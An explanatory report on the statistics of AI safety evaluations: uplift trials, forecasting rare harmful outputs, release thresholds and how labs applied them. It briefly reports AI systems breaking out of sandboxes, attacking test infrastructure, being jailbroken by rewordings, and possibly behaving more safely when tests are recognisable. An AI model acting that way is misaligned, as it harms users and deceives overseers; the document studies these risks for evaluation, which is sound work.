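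| Medicine, variation and size | 77% | −29% to +70% | −50% to +143% |

The analyst's summary gives −55% to +193% as the range to expect in repeated trials, though it notes that this range leaves out study-specific effects. In the table, this is the interval for the average effect under one of the economic priors. The matching interval for a new study is much wider, from less than a third of the time taken without AI to four and a half times that time. It still leaves out the new study's own sampling error, which would widen it only slightly.

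The method's weakness is that the trial provides no information about *τ*. If an analyst starts with no view about *μ*, a result of +19% is as probable with a large *τ* as with a small one, because *μ* can always shift to make up the difference, so the posterior for *τ* is identical to the prior. Fixing *τ* at 0.1 would give a 91% probability of an average slowdown and a range of −13% to +63% for a new study, while fixing it at 0.3 would give 71% and a range of −49% to +177%. The quoted range of 66% to 79% therefore measures how much the answer varies across five chosen priors, and other defensible priors would give answers outside it.

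Still, anyone who applies the 19% slowdown to other developers without comment has also chosen a prior, by setting *τ* to zero, and that prior is much less plausible. It is harder to say whether medicine and economics are suitable sources, and the economic collection contained only six sets of trials. The analyst also suspects that the intervals are too narrow, because the possible effects of AI grow as it moves from helping people with their tasks to doing the tasks for them. AI tools also change between studies, whereas trials of a drug test roughly the same drug each time. A steady improvement in AI systems would push all later results in the same direction, which random variation around a fixed average can't represent.

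### What METR found next

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new developers (from 15% less to 9% more).

Both estimates fall outside the first trial's confidence interval and inside every prediction interval in the table. This is only weak evidence for the prediction intervals, because they are wide enough to contain almost any result. The gap between the first trial and the new developers is larger than sampling error would usually produce (p = 0.03), and it would imply a *τ* of about 0.13. But two results give only a very rough estimate of *τ*, and the second result has problems.

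METR's second experiment covered more than 800 tasks, over three times as many as the first, but METR trusts it less. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the new data an unreliable signal. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so their recorded times were unreliable. METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than the estimates, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much larger.

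Giving everyone the same task avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants can't hold back tasks in this design, and nobody has to work without AI. However, it compares two AI systems, so it doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI, and a single task can't show how much results vary between tasks.

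METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and 3 times in speed. METR doubts that the gains were this large. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how far developers had misjudged their speed in earlier research. Even when people report both accurately, gains in speed and value can differ. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value, and finds that these can diverge substantially when people change what they work on. For example, people may take up a task only because AI makes it ten times faster, and doing it may add little value.

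### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Even if later uses resemble the test exactly, a failure rate too low to show up in testing can produce many failures once the system is widely used. After 1,000 test runs without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. At that rate, a million similar uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 runs are too few to show that. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 runs, and would then fail about 100 times in a million uses. Evaluators would need about three million runs without a failure to bring the upper bound down to one failure in a million uses.

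Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, get more information from each test query by measuring a probability where an ordinary test records a pass or a failure. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, measure the *elicitation probability* *p*, the probability that the AI system's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
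3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*. The score there, −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, is the forecast for the most dangerous of *n* queries, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach this form. With every tenfold increase in queries, the exponent of the worst query's elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor. If the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Repeating that reduction gives a forecast of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

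Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Overestimates are the safer error here, but the average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, mostly on very small probabilities.

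For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would exceed 50% three times out of four. The researchers never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, gave no uncertainty for individual forecasts, and drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. A forecast from a thousand queries to a billion would extrapolate by six orders of magnitude, twice the most they tested.

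A later paper addresses the cost of measuring such small probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling, the technique behind the shortcut for leave-one-out cross-validation. They alter the AI system's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration:

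estimated probability = average over samples of [ P(answer, original system) / P(answer, altered system) × harmful ]

where "harmful" is 1 or 0. A harmful answer that the alteration made 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples the method could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000, for which 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer at all. Overall it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

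The researchers put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. When they took only its most likely answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When they tried each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74%. Harmless-looking changes of wording also had a large effect. For one question about spreading prejudice, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording, but 28% with the worst of 25 rewordings. An evaluator who tested only the original wording, however many times, would have missed this.

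Angell and colleagues then tested whether their estimates could predict the risk from unseen queries. They used a random 30% of 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests to forecast how dangerous the worst of the rest would be, and the forecasts were close. The task was fairly easy, though, because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. If the researchers split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, almost every request had versions in both sets. Leaving out whole requests would have been a harder test and closer to release conditions, where users ask things that no evaluator thought of. The work also covers only small open-weight systems and single questions, and it relies on an automated grader that can make mistakes.

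### Errors that more runs do not reduce

For a success rate, the average squared error of an estimate from *n* runs is

bias² + variance / *n*

and more runs reduce only the second term. *Elicitation*, the effort that evaluators make to bring out a system's full ability, is a common source of bias. Suppose that a system would succeed 40% of the time with good tools and instructions, but only 20% of the time with those the evaluators used. Two successes in ten runs give an interval from 3% to 56%, which includes the 40%. Two hundred successes in 1,000 runs give an interval from 18% to 23%, which excludes it. The larger test measures the wrong rate more precisely, and a reader has more reason to believe it.

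In human trials, elicitation also depends on the participants. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, in areas from biosecurity to education, about what makes such studies hard to interpret. One expected little uplift among people who had never used AI systems, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. A trial with untrained participants may therefore be weak evidence about users a year later.

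The experts were mostly concerned with what the studies measured, whether AI caused the difference, and how far the results would generalise, rather than with sample size. Paskov and colleagues therefore left statistical estimation out of their classification. They rated each problem for how specific it is to language models, but did not rank the problems by seriousness. They interviewed a small, mostly American group, with one person from an AI company. The interviews still give a good picture of what experienced researchers worry about.

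Several experts worried that their tasks were unrealistic. One who worked on a cybersecurity trial said that "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" To study a harmful outcome, researchers also have to choose one route to it, and another expert warned that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. Adding participants would make the result for the chosen route more precise but would not test the others. Researchers also cannot enrol real attackers, so they study students or professionals, whose skills and motives may be quite different.

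The comparison group can also bias the result, because participants who are supposed to work without AI can easily open a chatbot. If a fifth of them did so and benefited as much as the group given AI, the measured difference would be a fifth too small at any sample size. The difference can also be too large, since participants know whether they have AI and may try harder or give up sooner as a result.

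The AI system may change during a study. One expert described a system that kept the same name but began to refuse more requests after an update that the research team did not control. If everyone in the AI group gets the update at once, the comparison between groups may still be valid, but the result describes a mixture of two systems. One possible remedy that Paskov and colleagues list is for developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a trial.

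Changes after the trial are harder to deal with. A trial of today's users measures only how well people use an AI system now. The experts distinguished this from how well people would use it after a few years of practice, which is often what a safety decision depends on. The tools used for comparison also change, as ordinary search and office software increasingly include AI. If each new trial compares a system only with the tools available at the time, a series of small uplifts could hide a large total increase in what people can do.

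Finally, an AI system may behave differently when its inputs reveal that it is being tested. If it is safer in tests than in ordinary use, even ten thousand test runs would produce a narrow interval that understates the risk in ordinary use. Evaluators can make their tests harder to distinguish from real use, and compare test results with monitored use after a limited release.

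## From an uncertain estimate to a release recommendation

When someone turns the estimate into a decision, small differences matter more than they should. AISI's paper on HiBayES, its method for analysing nested evaluation data, gives the example of a rule that treats 25% correct answers on a benchmark as the level of concern. A score of 75% would make the decision clear, but few people would call a system that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% risky. Adding questions would hardly help, because a score of 25.1% would need over 700,000 questions for its 95% interval to lie wholly above 25%.

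AISI suggests comparing the whole interval with the threshold. If the interval contains the 25% threshold, the evaluator still needs a rule for what to do next.

### Three rules and the burden of proof

An evaluator could restrict or delay a release when the estimate is above the threshold, when the lower bound is above it (the data show danger), or when the upper bound is above it (the data don't rule danger out). The table applies each of these three rules to a test of 100 questions, using exact one-sided 95% bounds.

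| Act when this exceeds 25% | Correct answers needed | Chance of acting if the true rate is 20% | Chance of acting if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 26 | 9% | 84% |
| Lower bound | 33 | 0.2% | 29% |
| Upper bound | 18 | 73% | 99.8% |

The lower-bound rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. Under this rule, a system with a true rate of 30%, which is over the threshold, goes unrestricted 71% of the time. The upper-bound rule puts the burden on whoever wants to release, and it restricts a system with a true rate of 20% almost three-quarters of the time. Using the estimate alone places the burden on neither side, and a system exactly at the threshold has a roughly even chance of being restricted.

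With small samples, the choice of rule can matter more than the results. On a test of ten questions, the lower-bound rule restricts a system only if it answers at least six correctly. The upper-bound rule restricts every system, even one that answers none correctly, because the upper bound after zero successes in ten is 26%. A developer that wants to release therefore has a reason to run a larger test under the upper-bound rule and a smaller one under the lower-bound rule.

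### Weighing the two mistakes

Decision theory replaces the choice between bounds with a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *C* the cost of a needless delay and *L* the loss from a harmful release. In the simplest version, a correct decision costs nothing. The expected losses are then

hold back: (1 − *p*) × *C*

release: *p* × *L*

Holding back is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

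*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a harmful release is 19 times as bad as a needless delay, delaying is better when the probability that the release would be harmful is above 1/20, or 5%. If the two are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%.

The three rules correspond roughly to three values of this cut-off. With a nearly flat prior and a reasonably large sample, a one-sided 95% lower bound above the threshold means the probability of danger exceeds 95%. An evaluator who delays release only then is acting as if a needless delay were 19 times as bad as a harmful release. Acting on the estimate implies the two errors are about equally bad, and the upper-bound rule implies a harmful release is 19 times as bad as a needless delay.

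### Ten clean trials

Now take a test of safeguards, where each trial either fails or is clean, and call the system dangerous if its true failure rate is above 10%. With a uniform prior, *n* clean trials give a Beta(1, *n* + 1) posterior, and the probability of danger is

P(*θ* > 0.1) = 0.9^(*n* + 1)

With a uniform prior, the probability that the true failure rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹¹, or 31%, after ten trials without a failure. This is far above a 5% cut-off. Bringing the probability below 5% takes 28 trials without a failure, or 45 trials in total if there is one failure.

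The uniform prior is less neutral than it looks, because it starts with a 90% probability of danger. Other priors give quite different answers.

| Prior for the failure rate | Probability of danger before testing | After ten clean trials | Clean trials needed for less than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 90% | 31% | 28 |
| Beta(2, 8), average 20% | 77% | 42% | 37 |
| Beta(1, 9), average 10% | 39% | 14% | 20 |
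| Beta(1, 19), average 5% | 14% | 4.7% | 10 |
| Even odds that the rate is zero, otherwise uniform | 45% | 3% | 7 |

The Beta(2, 8) prior starts with a lower probability of danger than the uniform prior, but more clean trials are needed to justify release under it. This is because it gives very little weight to failure rates near zero, the rates that clean trials support.

The number of clean trials required grows slowly as *L* increases. If a harmful release were 999 times as bad as a needless delay, the cut-off would be 0.1%, and with a uniform prior 65 clean trials would be enough. But this assumes that the test can detect the danger. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the test can't detect it at all, and that in that case the system is as likely to be dangerous as not. No number of clean trials could bring the probability of danger below 5%, because a test that detects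 nothing always gives clean results.

### When further trials are worth the delay

More trials are useful only if some possible result would change the decision. To calculate their value, the evaluator lists the results they could produce, chooses the better action for each, and averages the expected losses, weighting each by the probability of its result. The trials are worth at most the expected loss of deciding now minus this average.

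Suppose the first ten trials were clean, the prior was uniform and *L* is 19 times *C*. Holding back now has an expected loss of 0.69*C*.

| Extra trials | Results that would allow release | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | None | 0 |
| 18 | No failures | 2% of *C* |
| 40 | At most one failure | 26% of *C* |
| 90 | At most four failures | 40% of *C* |

Seventeen extra trials are worthless because even if all were clean, the probability of danger would be 5.2%, still above the cut-off. Eighteen trials have a 38% chance of all being clean, which would bring the probability to 4.7%. That is so close to the cut-off that releasing would be hardly better than holding back, so 18 trials are worth little. A larger batch is worth more because it can bring the probability well below the cut-off and can still support release after one or two failures.

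The evaluator then compares these figures with the time and money that testing takes. If *C* is the loss from a three-month delay and 90 more runs take a week, waiting for them loses at most 8% of *C*, so the runs are worth doing unless they are very expensive. An eight-week human trial, like the one with 153 novices, could save only five weeks of the delay.

### Checking the results as they arrive

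If an evaluator plans 90 trials but checks the results early and stops when they are good enough, the system gets several chances to pass by luck. Suppose a developer checks after 29, 46, 61, 76 and 89 trials and releases as soon as the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is below 10%. This rule allows no failures at the first check and one more at each later check, up to four at the last. If the true failure rate is exactly 10%, any one of these checks alone would pass the system slightly less than 5% of the time, but together they pass it about 11% of the time.

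The remedy is to set the number of checks and the standard for each before testing begins. The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the five checks, which raises the number of clean trials needed at the first check from 29 to 44. ARREST, the resuscitation trial mentioned earlier, likewise used a stricter standard, 98.6%, for an interim analysis. The plan should also cover when to stop early because of danger and how to treat runs that crash.

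As Bayesian analysts often point out, the posterior depends only on the prior and the data, not on why testing stopped, provided the evaluator reports every run. But with a uniform prior and a 5% cut-off, a Bayesian evaluator would allow release just one trial earlier at each stopping point than a frequentist evaluator, and would pass about as many systems at the threshold. A regulator who wants to know how often a procedure passes such systems therefore needs to know the stopping rule, whichever kind of statistics the evaluator uses.

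### Releases that can be restricted or reversed

Developers can usually choose a restricted release, with blocked requests and closer monitoring, instead of a full release or a full delay. Suppose that the restrictions cut the loss from a dangerous system by 90%. If the system is safe, they inconvenience legitimate users, but the loss is a fifth of that from a full delay.

| Option | Loss if the system is safe | Loss if it is dangerous |
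|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 19*C* |
| Restricted release | 0.2*C* | 1.9*C* |
| Hold back | *C* | 0 |

The restricted release now has the lowest expected loss when the probability of danger is between about 1.2% and 30%. With a uniform prior, 11 clean trials are enough to justify it. A full release needs 42 clean trials, up from 28 when the only alternative was to hold back, because its expected loss must now be lower than that of a restricted release, which is already fairly safe and loses fairly little through its restrictions.

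Anthropic's latest system is an example of a restricted release. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying system. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. If so, the restrictions now disrupt users less while protecting as well as before, which makes a restricted release the best choice over a wider range of probabilities.

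Being able to withdraw a system also lowers *L*, which is why the METR post on the novice trial accepts some releases before a full trial, provided that misuse is unlikely. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar case for systems that customers reach only through the developer's servers, since small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse. This argument holds only if the misuse is visible and the early cases are small. Withdrawing a system can't undo an attack, and once people can download the system, *L* has to include everything they might ever do with it. The same 28 clean trials could therefore be enough to justify a release on the developer's servers but far too few to justify a downloadable version.

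The METR post adds that safeguards can take months to build, so developers should start before a trial shows that they are needed. The loss rule supports this because preparing a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary is a much smaller loss than delaying a release. A much lower probability of danger therefore justifies preparing the safeguard.

### The objection that the numbers are arbitrary

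Nobody can measure *C* or *L* well, and the table of priors shows that reasonable people could ask for seven clean trials or 37. A developer could choose whichever numbers allow the release it already wants. A fixed threshold looks more objective, and outsiders can more easily check whether a developer has followed it.

But a fixed threshold involves the same judgements. Someone had to choose the 25% figure and decide whether the estimate or one of the bounds has to cross it, which implies a ratio between the two losses. AISI defends priors in a similar way, arguing that stating a prior lets other researchers criticise it, and that a uniform prior is often hard to defend when people know a good deal about earlier systems. Thresholds also change. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has sections on updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical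 weapons.

This reply shows that the judgements are unavoidable, but not that anyone's numbers are right. An evaluator can avoid some of the argument by working out which losses would justify a release. With a uniform prior, ten clean trials justify a full release only for someone who thinks a harmful release is less than 2.2 times as bad as a needless delay. Most people would put the ratio higher for a serious cyberattack, so they can agree to hold back without agreeing on *L*. The evaluator can also write down the prior and the losses before seeing the results, as with the stopping rule.

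Who sets the losses may matter more than their exact values. A developer bears much of the loss from a delay, while most of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on other people. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next system by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company that counts its lost lead in *C* but only its own legal and reputational risk in *L* will set its cut-off too high. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block releases would give part of that judgement to people with no competitive lead to protect.

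### OpenAI's standard for Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires two separate decisions. Staff first judge whether a system has reached a capability threshold, and then whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Safeguards for a system at the High level must meet that standard before release, and those for a system at the Critical level must also meet it during development. In the loss rule, the capability judgement mainly concerns *p* and the safeguards reduce *L*, which is why OpenAI can release a system it has classed as Critical.

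On 7 August 2026 OpenAI applied the capability standard to Astra as an upper-bound rule. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. A system reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction. Before it had proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and arranged for outside organisations to test the system.

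By 1 September OpenAI had moved from "cannot rule out" to believing that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits. Because material from that test might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led sessions, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. Two days later OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

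The order of events makes sense under the loss rule. Pausing some internal work for a few weeks does much less harm than a serious cyberattack, so a modest probability was enough to justify the pause. But OpenAI attached no probability to "cannot rule out", and taken literally the phrase applies to almost any capable system, since no finite test rules a capability out completely. "Sufficiently minimize" has no number either, and the commentary on the framework criticised the required level of assurance as very unclear. In the results OpenAI published, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, and it never attacked the surrounding infrastructure in tests where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on Astra's true rate of attacks, and it doesn't say what refusal rate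 would have been too low.

### Anthropic's standards for Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, applies different standards to different risks.

| Risk | Anthropic's finding | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | The system still has several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in an earlier system | Upper bound, by expert judgement |
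| Faster AI research | Internal measures "do not show" a sustained doubling of pace due to AI | Lower bound or estimate |
| Novel cyberattack capabilities | "No indication" that the system can develop them | Lower bound |

For weapons, Anthropic gives a reason to think the ability is absent. For the other two risks, it reports that it didn't find the ability, which is weaker evidence and depends on how hard the evaluators looked. Anthropic didn't rely on the threshold alone, though. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and chose a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, even though this meant more false alarms.

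This mixture fits a policy change in February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy puts less emphasis on thresholds that rule a capability in or out and more on the overall level of risk, according to *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of an earlier Anthropic system card. An overall assessment can account for safeguards and uncertainty together, but outsiders will find it harder to say what result would have changed the decision.

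### A close case in November

In November 2026 Anthropic faced a real version of AISI's 24.9% problem. One of its thresholds concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of its research progress. The system card for Mythos 5.2, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, estimates that progress is 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic concluded that this system had not crossed the threshold. The estimate is below 2 but the upper bound is above it, so Anthropic would have reached the opposite conclusion under the "cannot rule out" standard that OpenAI used for Astra.

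The blogger objects that 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model gave a value of 2 or more. If we treat that share as a rough probability, Anthropic's conclusion that the threshold was not crossed is right only if missing a real crossing is less than about 2.1 times as bad as declaring a false one. Anthropic can fairly answer that the threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. Applying that share to the increase above 1 gives an estimate of 1.70 and an upper limit of 2.02. This strengthens Anthropic's case, but the interval still just reaches the threshold.

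The estimate also depends on choices that the interval leaves out. METR estimated 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier Anthropic system card gave 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased systems. A secondary account, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices. Outsiders can't easily settle which choice is best, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

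The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold after all. According to the explanation quoted by the blogger, the policy applies where the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" the acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future systems. The filing is compatible with the system card, because the card covered one system and the filing covered the company's overall rate of progress. But the word "expect" makes the threshold depend on a forecast, and the quoted wording doesn't specify how probable a doubling must be to count as expected.

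## Communicating the uncertainty to decision makers

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found that readers trusted a number slightly less when they saw it with a range, and much less when they saw it with a vague sentence about the uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. Evaluators may be tempted to leave the interval out of a summary to avoid the small loss of trust that a range causes.

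### Ranges, words and trust

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then gave ratings on seven-point scales.

| What people read | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
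|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, a sentence saying the number was uncertain lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, while a numerical range lowered it by 0.15. The sentence also lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range hardly affected it. A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that an unquantified warning lowered trust more than a range did, and advises communicators not to replace a known range with "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

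Small differences in format mattered too. In the third experiment, readers did not notice any uncertainty when the only sign of it was the word "estimated". They still trusted the number when the range appeared beside the estimate, but trusted it less when the range replaced the estimate or was written as "±99,000". The fourth experiment used figures on migration, a subject on which British opinion is divided. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

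In the second experiment, Van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and readers' sense of how uncertain the number was barely changed. They suggest that people could not tell a wide range from a narrow one without context. An evaluator who reports "30% (7% to 65%)" from ten runs therefore can't assume that readers will see how uncertain the result is. It helps to add that the result fits both a system that rarely succeeds and one that usually does.

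All of these readers were members of the public reading about official statistics, with no decision to make. The BBC range was also very narrow, at 3.7% to 4.1% unemployment. An official who must approve or delay a release has more reason to study an interval and can ask the evaluators about it, but may be looking for a reason to do what they already prefer. The experiments give evaluators good reason not to hide ranges from the public, but they are weaker evidence of what an official will do with one.

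Readers may also misinterpret probability words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked participants, most of them lay people, to interpret sentences from the panel's reports, and many took the phrase to mean something well below 90%. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the panel's.

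### Charts

Bar charts with error bars are the usual way to show an interval, but people misread them. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a "within-the-bar" bias, in which viewers think values inside the bar are more likely than values outside it. Error bars do little to correct this. If a system succeeds in three of ten trials, the bar runs from 0% to 30%, so a true rate of 20% would look more plausible than one of 40%. But the result fits 40% slightly better, because a system with that rate would get exactly three successes 21% of the time, against 20% for the lower rate.

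*Error Bars Considered Harmful* (Correll and Gleicher, 2014) compared bar charts with designs that treat both sides of the estimate alike. One of these was the gradient plot, a band of colour that fades with distance from the estimate. People who saw gradient plots made judgements closer to the statistically correct ones. Arawjo chose gradient plots for his evalstats package for this reason, and because they are compact and work in a text-only window. Correll and Gleicher recruited their participants through crowdsourcing, so this is again evidence about lay readers.

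A fading band may also discourage some readers from assuming that every value within an error bar is equally probable, a mistake described in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*. Three successes in ten are about 13 times as likely if the true rate is 30% as if it is 65%, although both rates lie within the exact 95% interval.

A chart with the wrong interval can mislead even people who read it correctly. In an experiment in *Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020), participants saw either a confidence interval for a treatment's average effect or a much wider interval showing how individual outcomes varied. Those who saw the confidence interval overestimated the effect and were willing to pay more for the treatment. Similarly, if a chart of a human uplift trial shows only group averages, AI access could look more reliably useful to each person than it is.

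### "No effect" and "worst case"

The trust experiments show how "no significant difference" gets reported as "no effect". In the first experiment, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.21 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.43 to a rise of 0.01. That was not significant, and van der Bles and colleagues concluded that only the verbal statement had reduced trust. When they combined all four experiments, the small effect of the range became significant, which the first experiment had been too small to show. They also write that the width of the range did not affect perceived uncertainty, but the p-value for that comparison was 0.055, which is weak evidence that width had no effect.

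Reading a non-significant result as no effect makes a system look harmless in a safety evaluation. An evaluator can prevent this mistake by reporting the largest effect compatible with the data. For example, in the trial of novices in a laboratory, "AI access did not significantly help" leaves out that the data were compatible with a success rate 6.9 percentage points higher with AI access.

A reader may mistake the upper limit of an interval for the worst that could happen. Even if every assumption is right, a 95% credible interval leaves a 2.5% probability that the true value lies above its upper limit. If an evaluator reports such intervals for 20 unrelated abilities, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the true values lies above its interval.

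The limit also applies only to the quantity estimated, which in the laboratory trial was an average effect on novices. Readers are much less likely to misuse the label "upper limit for the average novice" than "maximum uplift", although the longer label is clumsier.

### A ratio without its base rate

The headline result of the computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues is that novices with AI systems were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their summary on the website of Scale AI, where several of them worked, repeats the 4.16 without saying how accurate either group was. Their paper reports that about 5 out of 100 answers were correct without AI and just over 17 out of 100 with it.

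Those rates differ by a factor of about 3.4, not 4.16. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since the interval around it is labelled an odds-ratio interval in the paper. Odds ratios and ratios of rates are close when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common. The table shows what the same odds ratio would mean for tasks of different difficulty.

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Ratio of the rates | Difference |
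|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 | 3 points |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 | 13 points |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 | 31 points |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 | 31 points |

A decision maker who hears only "four times" can't tell which row applies. For a task that novices almost never complete, a fourfold increase may still leave nearly all of them failing. Whether that is tolerable or alarming may depend on how many people will try, so the ratio and both rates belong in the same sentence. With a base rate of 5%, the published interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of about 12% to 27%.

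Zhang and colleagues describe the overall rates as adjusted for variability, which probably means they apply to a typical participant and question. The unadjusted averages with AI were higher, at 25% to 42%, on all five sets of short questions for which the paper quotes them. With AI, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on a test of virology troubleshooting, and from 10.4% to 41.3% on one about handling human pathogens.

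On the longest task, a virology design problem that could take up to 13 hours, the AI group scored 53.4% and the internet group 58.2%. The researchers suspect that AI made little difference because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. About 15 people attempted the task, so the similar scores don't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

Ten of the study's 57 participants, none with a scientific background, answered the questions in six of the eight benchmarks over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually did one programming task each. A summary that gives only "57 participants and eight benchmarks" suggests more independent evidence than the study has, because most of the benchmarks depended on the same ten people.

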